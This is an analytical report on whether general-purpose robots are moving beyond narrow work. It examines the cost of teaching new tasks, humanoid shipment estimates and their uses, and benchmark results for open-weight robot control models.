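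Households may care less about hourly cost, because a robot can work slowly while its owner is out. Rivière and Denain judged that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large consumer market even at around $20,000. NEO is already priced at about that level, which suggests that ability limits the use of home robots more than price does.

The number of tasks a robot can do also affects its hourly cost. A home robot that only folds laundry might have half an hour of work a day. Under the assumptions in the first row, it would cost $292 per hour of human work replaced. With enough other chores to fill five hours a day, it would cost $29. A general-purpose robot can therefore cost much less per hour than a specialized one with the same purchase price, as long as the extra chores cost little to teach.

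### Why the cost of a new task keeps robots narrow

Suppose it costs $5,000 to teach a robot a new task and test it. A factory that runs the robot on that task for 20 hours a day recovers the cost quickly, because the $5,000 works out to about 68 cents per running hour in the first year. A household chore that takes ten minutes a week fills less than nine hours a year, so the cost is almost $580 per hour. It therefore makes sense for the factory to teach the robot one job and keep it there, but not for the household to teach it the chore.

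A maker can spread the $5,000 over many customers. If it teaches the chore once and 10,000 households use it, the cost comes to about 6 cents per running hour in the first year. But this works only if the robot can do the chore in homes where nobody has trained it. The cost of a new task is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether the maker pays it once or at every site. Figure's 30-home test is encouraging because the company taught each chore once, in other places, but the robot's success rate was too low for customers to rely on it.

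Most homes have many chores that come up rarely, such as descaling a kettle or putting away holiday decorations. A robot maker can justify the cost of teaching towel folding long before it can justify the cost of teaching these. As the cost per task falls, the tasks worth teaching expand from daily factory jobs to common household chores, and eventually to chores that come up once a year.

### What GEN-1 needed for each task

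The best published evidence that teaching robots new tasks has become cheaper comes from GEN-1, a model that the California company Generalist introduced in April 2026. Generalist first trained the model on more than half a million hours of recordings from people who wore sensors during everyday activities, with no data from robots. It then adapted the model to each task with about one hour of robot data, from which the model had to learn both the task and how to control that robot.

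| Task | GEN-0 design without base training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-0 is the model Generalist had released five months earlier. The company's reported averages match the averages of these three tasks, so the well-known 99% appears to come from them alone. Generalist also showed GEN-1 sorting auto parts into kits, folding T-shirts and packing blocks, but published no comparison for those tasks.

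Generalist supports its claims with long runs. GEN-1 serviced vacuums and folded boxes more than 200 times each without intervention, packed phones more than 100 times and packed blocks more than 1,800 times. A robot with a 99% success rate would have only about a 13% chance of completing 200 attempts without a failure. The true rates may be higher than 99%, or the company may have shown its best runs. The block-packing run is stronger evidence, because a robot with a 99% success rate would have almost no chance of succeeding 1,800 times in a row.

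GEN-1 also folds boxes faster, taking 12.1 seconds per box, while GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's older model π0 each take about 34 seconds on identical boxes. With the same robot working the same hours, that lowers the cost of each folded box by 64%, a larger saving than halving the robot's price would bring.

These results are compatible with effective narrowness, because each 99% figure measures the model's performance on a task after Generalist had trained it for that task. The figures don't cover work in an unfamiliar home or a job that a customer has just thought of. The fine-tuning may even have made the model worse at other jobs, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

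Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99% success, and that some jobs need higher success rates or speeds. For example, at 15.5 seconds per phone, its phone-packing robot would pack about 230 an hour, so a 1% failure rate would mean more than two failures an hour.

An hour of data also contains many more demonstrations of a short task than of a long one. If folding a box takes half a minute, an hour contains about 120 demonstrations, not far from the hundreds per task that Scientific American described, but only three of a 20-minute kitchen cleanup would fit in the same time. GEN-1's result is therefore weak evidence that an hour would be enough to teach a long chore.

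### The services that opened in October

On October 13, 2026, Physical Intelligence and Generalist each opened a waitlist for access to its best models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's computers. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), its customers upload demonstrations, start fine-tuning on computers that the company manages, and then run the finished model over the internet. If the robot fails in testing, the customer uses the failures to decide which demonstrations to collect next and repeats the process.

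Early users have applied Physical Intelligence's models to different machines and jobs, including folding laundry, portioning food in commercial kitchens and driving a wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah. This variety shows that the base model is general, but customers generally fine-tune it for a single application. Understanding Robots reports that the company asks waitlist applicants how many hours of teleoperation data they have already collected for their task, which would be unnecessary if the model could do any job on request.

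Almond, an early user that makes a two-armed robot called Axol, worked with the service for four days to get a model that removes rough edges from spacers used in Axol's own assembly. Physical Intelligence gives no success rate for this job. Assuming one engineer did the work at $800 a day, the four days would cost $3,200, while an hour of demonstrations recorded by an operator earning $20 an hour would cost $20. The hours of robot data that companies report may therefore be a small part of what a new task costs.

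Testing can take even longer. Showing 99% success requires roughly 300 trials without a failure, which would take five hours of robot time for a one-minute task and 100 hours for a 20-minute task.

Generalist's waitlist form does not mention fine-tuning, although Understanding Robots expects that customers will need it for the best results. In the same month, another startup, Dream Labs, offered a model that needs no fine-tuning for the task, but only on stationary two-armed robots. Customers who have other kinds of robot or need better performance still have to fine-tune.

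These services could eventually make the cost of a new task easy to track, because customers would see a price for each round of fine-tuning, but there is little price data so far. According to Understanding Robots, another newsletter writer has reported that Physical Intelligence is not yet charging its partners. A free trial for selected companies is very weak evidence of what teaching a robot a new task will cost an ordinary buyer.

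### When teaching becomes nearly free

The less time it takes to teach a robot a task, the less it matters whether the robot already knows it. One measure is how many times the robot must do a chore, such as one that takes a person ten minutes a week, before it has saved as much time as someone spent teaching it.

| Time spent teaching | Repetitions needed to repay it | At one repetition a week |
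|---|---|---|
| Four eight-hour days | 192 | 3.7 years |
| One hour | 6 | 6 weeks |
| Ten minutes | 1 | 1 week |

Many people would spend ten minutes teaching a robot this chore, but almost nobody would spend four days. A new housekeeper also has to be shown where the plates go, and nobody would call the housekeeper narrow for that. If an owner can teach a robot any ordinary chore in a few minutes, without an engineer or a remote operator, the robot can do an open-ended range of jobs, whether the company calls the teaching fine-tuning or instruction.

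The results so far are a long way from this. GEN-1's hour of data was for short tasks at a workbench, and Generalist's own engineers handled the training. The company expects later models to need less data per task, and in some tests GEN-1 already matched GEN-0 with a tenth as much. Another tenfold reduction would cut the hour to six minutes, but it would not shorten the testing, which depends on the reliability a buyer wants to prove.

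Even with a better model, ISO 10218 would still require a risk assessment for each new industrial job. If each assessment takes a week, factories will continue to use robots for only a few jobs even after teaching them becomes trivial. The standard doesn't cover homes, so owners could add chores much faster than anyone could review them.

While each new task takes engineers days of work, the maker has a list of what its robot has learned. If owners could teach the robot themselves, the maker would no longer know everything it has learned, which would be a serious problem for anyone writing a safety case. Generalist's GEN-1 also does things nobody taught it on purpose, such as shaking a bag to settle its contents and reaching for falling objects. The company notes that such improvisation can be a liability as well as a strength. Reaching for a falling object could be dangerous, for example,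 if the object is a knife and a child is nearby.

### Whether cheap robots are themselves the signal

The price of a robot may be a useful sign too, alongside the cost of teaching it. Computers spread when they became cheap, and a $4,400 humanoid is some reason to expect the same of robots. Understanding Robots credits the G1 with making research on humanoid software much more accessible, which led to a boom in new methods. Cheap robots may therefore help to bring down the cost of new tasks, with a delay.

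Low prices, though, are weak evidence that general-purpose robots have already moved beyond narrow work. Unitree sold its humanoids in 2025 mostly to universities and laboratories, according to Investor.bg, and SemiAnalysis writes that buyers have not seen them as useful beyond research and entertainment. A researcher can buy a robot that does nothing useful yet in order to work on making it useful, and a performer needs one that can repeat a routine.

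Unitree's prospectus supports this reading. The difficult feats it lists for the company's humanoids are flips, dances, fights, races and martial arts, with no household or factory work. Ten of the 12 core technologies it describes, including motors, joints and motion control, are in mass production. Another, the general model meant to let a humanoid do many tasks, is still in basic research, even though the average price of Unitree's humanoids has fallen by 72%.

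Low prices affect how quickly robots could take on new work, because more robots will already be in owners' hands if better software arrives. Unitree's founder said in October that the company had made between 10,000 and 20,000 G1s. If someone develops a policy that learns new chores cheaply on the G1, owners of the programmable versions could install it without buying another robot. The number of jobs these robots do could then rise sharply while prices and sales stayed the same.

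## How many robots are shipped and what they are used for

If general-purpose robots became useful, people would buy more of them. Research firms estimate that makers shipped roughly four to five times as many humanoids in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, but the firms disagree about how many robots were shipped and what buyers use them for.

### Counts for 2025 and 2026

Estimates for humanoid robots in 2025 range from about 7,000 to about 18,000 units. The lowest is from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, according to TechNode, and Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. The highest is from the research firm IDC, reported in Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments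 at about 18,000 units in 2025*.

Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, according to GDN Online (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026).

| Counted by | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Of which AgiBot | Of which Unitree | Of which all other makers |
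|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 7,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Omdia | 13,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | 22,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| IDC | 18,000 | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |

Only Counterpoint appears to have published third-quarter figures for humanoid robot shipments. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports over 16,000 shipped worldwide in the quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year.

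### Why the totals differ

IFR's height cutoff probably explains most of the gap between its count and Omdia's. IFR counts only full-size humanoids, above 140 centimeters, and Unitree's popular G1 is about 127. AgiBot's X series is also small. If we subtract the 4,200 robots that Omdia attributes to Unitree and the 1,846 X-series robots that AgiBot had built, Omdia's 13,000 falls to about 7,000. The close match with IFR's count is partly luck, because this also subtracts some full-size Unitree robots.

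IFR also leaves out consumer and military humanoids, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). IFR does not require a humanoid to have legs, but Unitree does, and its 2025 total excludes two-armed robots on wheels. This difference in definition affects which company leads the market. Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?* (2026) lists 1,412 wheeled G-series robots among the first 5,000 robots that AgiBot produced. Without them, AgiBot would have had about 3,600 robots to Unitree's 5,500.

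Totals for the same maker and year can differ. Omdia estimated that Unitree shipped 4,200 humanoids in 2025, while the company's prospectus lists 5,215 sold, and a company statement in January gave over 5,500 shipped and over 6,500 produced. A production count can therefore be more than 50% higher than an outside estimate of shipments.

For the first half of 2026, IDC reports the highest total of the three firms but the lowest count for Unitree. IDC counts about twice as many robots from smaller makers as the other two firms do, which accounts for all of its higher total. It may track more companies or include more kinds of robot body.

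Two Chinese industry bodies give much higher figures. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers in the same six months, and Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports over 40,000 from China. The two figures differ by about a third and neither is broken down by maker, so they are weak evidence.

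### Humanoids beside industrial robots

These totals are small compared with those for industrial robots. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. Counterpoint counted about 54,000 humanoids for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. Even if all of them still work, that is only around 1% of the five million industrial robots in operation.

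Far fewer humanoids are in factories. Counterpoint's shares imply that about 3,900 went to manufacturing and warehousing in the first half of 2026. IFR expects factories to install 655,000 industrial robots this year, which over six months would be about 84 for each of those humanoids. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that carmakers were piloting single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids per plant.

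### Two accounts of what buyers do with them

Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global seem to contradict each other about what the robots are used for. Counterpoint puts entertainment, performance, data production and research above 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial applications" above 70%, up from about 50% a year earlier. The two figures cannot both be right if the categories have their ordinary meanings.

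Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026) gives Counterpoint's exact shares.

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% |
| Data production and research | 27% |
| Service and guidance | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% |

Smart Analytics Global probably counts entertainment as commercial, since a company that rents out dancing robots is a business. In Counterpoint's breakdown, entertainment, service, manufacturing and warehousing add up to 70.3%. Without entertainment, all the other categories, including research, add up to only 66.4%. So if both firms counted a similar mix of robots, the 70% figure must include some entertainment robots.

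The two firms seem to be looking at much the same market. According to a news item on Counterpoint Research's site, they rank the same five makers in the same order and both give Unitree a 31% share.

According to Humanoid.guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs*, factory automation and logistics operators are the main source of demand in Smart Analytics Global's data. In Counterpoint's data, however, they account for under 18%. The difference may arise because Smart Analytics Global classifies some robots by buyer, so that a carmaker's robot counts as industrial even if it only produces training data. This is a guess, because the firm has not published its definitions.

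Other evidence is closer to Counterpoint's account. IDC found that about 69% of humanoids in the same period went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centers, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Interact Analysis that only about 10% of the more than 20,000 humanoids produced worldwide in 2025, or around 2,000, went into real-world applications.

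Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026) attributes 23% of 2025 humanoid robot revenue to manufacturing and warehousing. Their share of units was only about 18% in early 2026, even after rising, according to Counterpoint. Factory humanoids probably cost more than the small ones that perform on stage, so revenue share overstates how common factory work is.

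Shipments shifted toward service work in the third quarter. Counterpoint found that parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth, while factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Total shipments were about 5,000 higher than in an average quarter of the first half. Based on Counterpoint's market shares, the Chinese maker UBTECH supplied about 2,700 of those, partly through a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions. Robots that greet visitors may never have to pick anything up.

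### Why volume says little about narrowness

Robot vacuums show that sales volume can be a poor guide to whether robots do more than narrow work. According to IFR's *Service robots see global growth boom* (2025), companies sold close to 20 million consumer robots in 2024, and machines for domestic chores such as floor cleaning and mowing were by far the largest group. IFR's total for 2025 was almost 34.2 million. The federation discourages comparisons between its annual reports because the sample of makers changes, but both totals are more than a thousand times the number of humanoids.

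A robot vacuum also does well on most of the other measures, even though it does only one job. It works in homes its maker has never seen, runs for long periods without a remote operator, and is cheap enough for millions of people to buy. A general-purpose robot could likewise become popular, reliable, and inexpensive as a machine for folding laundry, and it would still be confined to narrow work in practice.

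Humanoid counts also cover the wrong machines. They include robots that perform choreographed routines and may not run a general model, but leave out generalist robots that don't look human, such as the wheel loader in Utah that runs on Physical Intelligence's model. Nobody appears to publish a count of robots that run a general model.

### Distinct jobs per robot

A better measure would be the median number of different jobs that a robot at a customer's site finishes in a month without a person controlling it. The maker would report this figure, counting unused robots as zero.

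Counting jobs per robot matters because a company whose 1,000 robots do only one job each can still advertise 100 jobs if the fleet does 100 different jobs in total. The per-robot count would be one. Using the median matters because a few demonstration robots can raise the average. If 90 of a company's robots do one job each and ten demonstration robots do 41 each, the average is five jobs, but the median is one, which is what a typical customer gets.

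The count also depends on what qualifies as a different job. If folding towels and folding shirts are separate jobs, a robot could score 20 by doing only laundry. A reasonable rule is to count results that a customer would ask for separately, such as clearing the table or making the bed, and to fix the list of categories before collecting data. The maker should also report how many of the jobs counted were not on its own list when it delivered the robot, because the claim being tested requires that users pick the jobs.

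A simple count gives the same weight to a job the robot does all day and a job it did once for a visitor. Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure the diversity of species, and one of their formulas works here too:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of working time the robot spends on each job. A robot that divides its time equally among six jobs has an N of 6. One that spends 95% of its time sorting parcels and 1% on each of five other jobs has an N of about 1.1.

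In a factory, N is less misleading than the plain count. At home, the plain count may be more informative, because many chores are short and rare, and a robot is useful there because it can handle them. A month is too short to capture yearly chores or a factory robot that changes jobs every quarter, so a yearly figure would help.

### The evidence on range of work

No maker appears to publish how many jobs each of its robots does, so the evidence has to be less direct, such as repeat orders. Counterpoint reports that institutional customers keep ordering from Booster Robotics, which entered the top five in the third quarter. But its customers are mainly developers, schools and robot competitions, so the orders show that its robots are good to experiment with. Unitree's customers still tend to buy in small batches.

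Repeat orders from factories can be a sign of narrow work. AgiBot said in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) that its first workstation at one factory took about four months to go live, and that copies of it took one to two weeks each. In the time it takes to set up one new job, the company could copy an existing job roughly nine to 17 times, even if it worked on one station at a time. A factory owner who wants quick results will order more copies, and shipments would then grow quickly while each robot still did one job.

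Reassigning robots to different jobs would be much stronger evidence. If a factory moved the same robot from loading parts to inspecting them, without bringing back the maker's engineers, that robot would have a wider range than its first job suggested. There seem to be no public statistics on how often this happens. BMW's second project with Figure doesn't count as reassignment, because a newer robot took on the new job.

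Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes the G2, a robot that works in electronics assembly, parcel sorting, component inspection and machine loading. This shows that one product can be set up for several jobs, but not that any single machine does more than one of them. The article also reports that Aitu's sewing robots separated pieces of fabric with 97% success, for one product category and one type of fabric. Xinhua's summary is that such machines enter factories "one station and one repetitive task at a time".

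The best evidence of progress comes from work outside fenced areas. On September 24, AgiBot and the theme park operator Chimelong began the first phase of a deployment of more than 300 robots at a park in Zhuhai, where they entertain, teach, help visitors and work in hotels. Counterpoint expects about 1,000 robots at Chimelong's parks by the end of the year. Galbot, which makes a two-armed robot on four wheels, had automated shops in more than 120 locations by May. In pharmacies, its robots find medicines and prepare orders, but pharmacists still review the prescriptions.

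These robots now work outside factories, but most probably still do only a few kinds of tasks. A Galbot shop in Shanghai holds more than 300 products in nine square meters, but the robot's only job is to fetch what customers order. Even if the work stays narrow, the change of location matters to safety assessors because ISO 10218 does not cover places open to the public, and a child in a theme park behaves less predictably than a trained welder.

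### When shipments lag ability and when they run ahead

Shipments can lag behind what robots can do because buyers and makers need time. A company has to run a pilot, assess the risks, find the money and wait for delivery, and AgiBot's four months of setup come on top of that. The statistics add a further delay, since IFR published its count for 2025 in September 2026, when the newest robots in it were already nine months old. The count also doesn't capture software updates to existing robots.

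Shipments can grow faster than ability when buyers want robots for something other than useful work, most clearly for collecting training data. Khaleej Times' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a center in southern China with more than 100 humanoids, where people in headsets guide some of them through simple tasks. An experienced trainer gets about one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice one in 300. Staff said the center had no clear path to profit.

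Data production and research accounted for 27% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Companies and governments buy these robots because today's models still need more data. If robots learned new jobs easily, this demand might well shrink.

Government money is a large part of humanoid revenue. According to cash.ch's *Tech-Unternehmer* (2026), Chinese public bodies spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related products in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier and $6 million the year before that. IDC put worldwide humanoid revenue for the same half-year at just over $740 million, so public purchases could be as much as 31% of it. The true share is probably lower, because the spending figure includes related products, which can cost a lot. UBTECH won an $18 million contract to equip the training center, or as much as $180,000 per robot there.

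Xinhua reports that a Chinese state program aims to build the capacity to deploy humanoids at a scale of 10,000 by the end of the year. Such a target gives local officials a reason to buy robots whether or not the robots are ready. Interact Analysis found few large, long-term installations with a clear business case, according to Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026).

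In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences argues that growth now comes from real commercial use rather than demonstration orders and policy-backed pilots. The theme parks and pharmacies give this claim some support. But Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and not a neutral source on a state priority, and Counterpoint considers the factory projects unproven.

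Policy can reduce shipments too. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of new Chinese humanoids. If American sales fall next year, the drop will not be evidence of whether robots have become more capable.

### Forecasts for 2026 and the outcome so far

The table shows how many humanoids would have to ship between October and December for each forecast for this year to come true, given Counterpoint's count for the first nine months.

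| Forecast by | Humanoids in 2026 | Still needed after September |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint, in August | Over 50,000 | 12,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 60,000 | 22,000 |
| Bank of America | 90,000 | 52,000 |
| AgiBot, for its own shipments | 40,000 to 50,000 | 26,000 to 36,000 |

Counterpoint's forecast looks safe, since 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter alone. Smart Analytics Global's forecast would require shipments to grow by more than a third in one quarter, and Bank of America's would require them to more than triple. AgiBot had shipped about 14,300 humanoids by the end of September, so it will almost certainly miss its target unless it also counts other kinds of robot.

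Morgan Stanley's forecast for China was too low. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the bank expected humanoid sales there to slightly more than double this year, to around 28,000. IDC says about 78% of robots go to Chinese customers, and 78% of Counterpoint's worldwide count had already passed 28,000 by September.

An official at China's industry ministry said in July that the country would build more than 100,000 humanoids this year. That seems out of reach on Counterpoint's numbers, even allowing for robots that makers build but don't ship. It is quite possible if the Chinese industry report's figure of 40,000 for the first half is right. A forecast of shipments therefore needs to say whose count will be used to judge it.

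Forecasts of what humanoids would be used for have done worse than forecasts of how many there would be. In January, Counterpoint predicted that more than 100,000 humanoids would be installed by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of that year's installations. Installations are well on the way to that total. But factories and warehouses took under 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026, and their share would have to quadruple by next year to match the forecast. Counterpoint now expects clearer growth in logistics, consumer electronics and car supply chains in the first half of 2027.

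## How good the models are that anyone can download

The sixth measure is the quality of open-weight models for controlling robots, which people could install on robots they already own. A company can limit the jobs its own service accepts, but not what people do with a model they run and retrain themselves.

### What a company gives up with the weights

Physical Intelligence and Generalist offer models over the internet but keep the weights to themselves, so either company could decline a job, close an account or withdraw a model. According to Understanding Robots, Figure has so far only talked about selling its software together with its robots, so other hardware makers can't use it.

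Someone who downloads a robot policy can run it offline, fine-tune it on a job its developer wanted to exclude, and give others copies that the developer cannot take back. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institute was writing about language models, but the same reasoning applies to robots.

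1X plans to block cooking on its NEO robot at first. An assessor can rely on that block as long as only 1X's own model could cook with NEO's hands. Once an open model can do it too, the block works only if NEO's locks keep other software out. The programmable versions of Unitree's humanoids have no such lock, so an assessor of those robots should consider what the best open model can do as well as what the maker intended.

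### What open models are good for and what they require

Open models also make robots safer in some ways. Outside researchers can test a model thoroughly only if they have access to it, and most of the independent results below exist because testers could download the weights. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, released its model MolmoAct 2 with its training code and over 720 hours of demonstrations. Researchers can therefore check whether a task is in the training data before they call it new, which they can't do for the tasks in Figure's videos.

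According to the UK institute, users also benefit because they can keep their data private and nobody can change or shut down the model they rely on. Both matter in a home with many cameras. A fixed model also lets a tester complete thousands of trials on one version.

Users need more than a model's weights. None of the four models in the first round of PhAIL, the real-robot test described below, could do a simple picking task until the testers had fine-tuned it on about 13 hours of demonstrations. Even then, the best one moved only about half of the items in time.

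A general model may be unnecessary for a single easy job, though. Le Fil Robotique's *De 12 à 200 démonstrations* (2026) tested a low-cost arm on picking up an object among distractors. ACT, a policy trained from scratch, succeeded in one of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. Anyone who wants a robot to do one such job can already train a policy from scratch, so open general models matter most to people who want a robot to do many jobs.

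Computing power is less of an obstacle for robot policies than for language models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that the open language model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so most people who download it cannot run it. NVIDIA says the open robot policy π0.5 needs a little over 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have.

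### PhAIL and the time to success

Positronic Robotics runs the Physical AI Leaderboard, or PhAIL, which tests models on a real robot arm. In the first round, the arm moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Software picked the next model at random, and the operator did not know which one was running. The operator could intervene only by triggering a safety stop.

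Most robot tests count successes within a time limit. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, measures how long each item takes and plots a time-to-success curve:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

Here T is the time the robot needs for one item, and F(t) is the share of items it has moved within t seconds. If the robot drops an item where it can't recover it, T is infinite, so the curve of F(t) levels off below 100%. A fast but careless robot's curve rises more steeply and levels off sooner than that of a slow, careful one. Within 30 seconds, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 had moved 51% of the items and π0.5 had moved 47%.

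Arkhangelskiy computes a single score, human-relative throughput, by dividing the average time per item of a person teleoperating the same arm by the model's average time. An item that the robot loses for good counts as 240 seconds. If a robot moves nine items in 20 seconds each and loses the tenth, its average is 42 seconds. Against a human average of 10.5 seconds, it scores 25%. Without the lost item, it would have scored 53%.

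The table combines the results Positronic published in *Introducing PhAIL* in March 2026 with the relative throughput Arkhangelskiy calculated in May from a larger set of runs.

| | Items per hour | Items moved in time | Minutes between failures or assists | Throughput relative to teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, bare hands | 1,331 | 100% | – | – |
| Person, teleoperating the arm | 330 | 100% | – | 100% |
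| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 | 13.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 | 13.3% |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 | 10.5% |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 | 6.4% |

Positronic's headline result was that the best model, π0.5, worked at 5% of human throughput. That figure compares the model with a person using bare hands. A person operating the robot arm is about four times slower than that, and π0.5 moved 19% as many items per hour as the person operating the arm. A better model could close the second gap, but the first comes from the gripper, the arm and the controls. Relative throughput against teleoperation is lower, at 13.8%, probably because it also accounts for lost items.

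The figure of four minutes between assists probably reflects the length of a run, because Arkhangelskiy's formula counts an unfinished item as a failure. A typical run had eight items and a four-minute limit, and π0.5 usually ran out of time with about half of them still in the bin. The operator had to stop π0.5 for safety in only 4.2% of runs, or about once every hour and a half if each run lasted four minutes. That count leaves out items dropped outside the workspace, which somebody also has to pick up, so the true time between assists is probably between four minutes and an hour and a half.

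The ranking of the models depends on the measure. GR00T N1.6 led on items moved within 30 seconds and π0.5 on relative throughput, though the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance. ACT, which was trained only on the 13 hours of demonstrations, was the most likely to beat the person on a given item (13% of the time). It tended to succeed quickly or not at all. With general pretraining, π0.5 moved about 45% more items per hour than ACT, a fairly modest gain for a much larger model.

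These models were also sensitive to small changes. When Positronic put the camera on the opposite side from the full bin, the other bin blocked part of the view, and GR00T's completion rate fell by 22 percentage points. The models did best with spoons, the object with the most training data. This is weak evidence that more data would help, because Positronic tested only four objects and spoons may be easier to grip.

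### PhAIL from March to November

Results on PhAIL looked much better by November 2026. The leading model was 71.2% reliable, compared with 94.7% for a person teleoperating the arm, and worked faster than the models from the spring. Runway's Praxis-1 reached 65.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a closed general-purpose model, reached 64.1% but was slow.

These figures are not directly comparable with the March ones. In March the teleoperator moved every item, so the later human score of 94.7% suggests that the tasks, the scoring or the human baseline had changed. Positronic had said it planned to add insertion and small-part assembly, which are harder than moving spoons. If the new tasks are harder, the models improved more than the percentages suggest.

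A side-by-side trial gives better evidence that open models have improved. Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026) reports that Positronic tested three open models blind on a real robot arm, with 30 attempts each. FLUX 3 Action, from the German company Black Forest Labs, succeeded 28 times, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano 27 times and π0.5 13 times. The gap between the first two is too small to rank them, but both are clearly better than π0.5, which is more than a year older.

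The November leader on PhAIL belongs to the FLUX-mimic family, which Black Forest Labs developed with the company mimic robotics. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026) says that robots running FLUX-mimic have worked at the carmaker Audi. Neither company appears to have released FLUX-mimic's weights. If the leader is closed, the best open model trailed it by 5.5 points, much less than the 23.5 points by which the leader trailed a person operating the same arm.

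GPT-6 Astra's score is surprising for a model that OpenAI did not build mainly for robots, but its slowness limits its use. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains that the model pauses for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on the robot itself. A robot that depended on it would stop working when the internet connection failed.

### Which models are really open

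Open models differ in what their licenses allow. Runway released Praxis-1 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets companies build products on it without asking Runway, and published code for running and fine-tuning it. FLUX 3 Action's weights can also be downloaded freely, but its license forbids commercial use. That will keep most businesses from selling robots that run it, but would do little to stop someone who intends to misuse one.

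Ai2 has gone further than either company by releasing its training data. It quotes a user, Pham, who saw MolmoAct 2 do tasks it had not been trained on and called it "the GPT-2 moment of robotics". GPT-2 was an early language model that wrote fluent paragraphs but was not reliable enough for most work, so the comparison is only partly praise. A comparison in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) also lists π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and Cosmos 3 Nano as open.

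### RoboLab-120 by difficulty

PhAIL tests models after they have been trained on the job being tested. NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 is meant for generalist policies and has 120 simulated tasks for the same type of arm. It classes 64 tasks as simple, 39 as moderate and 17 as complex, based on the number of steps and the amount of reasoning they need. The table gives success rates for selected models as of December 5, 2026.

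| Model | Weights | All tasks | Simple | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Not confirmed | 86.0% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Not confirmed | 57.1% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 50.6% |
| Lakeside | Not confirmed | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% |
| Praxis-1 | Open | 46.2% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 40.0% |
| FLUX 3 Action | Open | 42.9% | 49.1% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| OASIS WAM | Closed | 39.0% | 41.4% | 37.9% | 32.4% |
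| Cosmos 3 Nano | Open | 36.8% | 40.6% | 35.4% | 25.3% |
| π0.5 | Open | 28.0% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | Open | 7.2% | 8.8% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Praxis-1 does slightly worse than FLUX 3 Action on simple tasks but much better on complex ones. The overall scores, which are about three points apart, don't show this. But the complex group has just 17 tasks, so a few of them could account for much of the difference.

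The top two entries, AMP1 and SenseNova-RoboRSI, are agents built on language models. AMP1 loses less than eight points between simple and complex tasks, while π0.5 loses more than half its success rate. This fits the *LADDER* results with chains of objects, where the systems that used a language model to choose each movement held up best.

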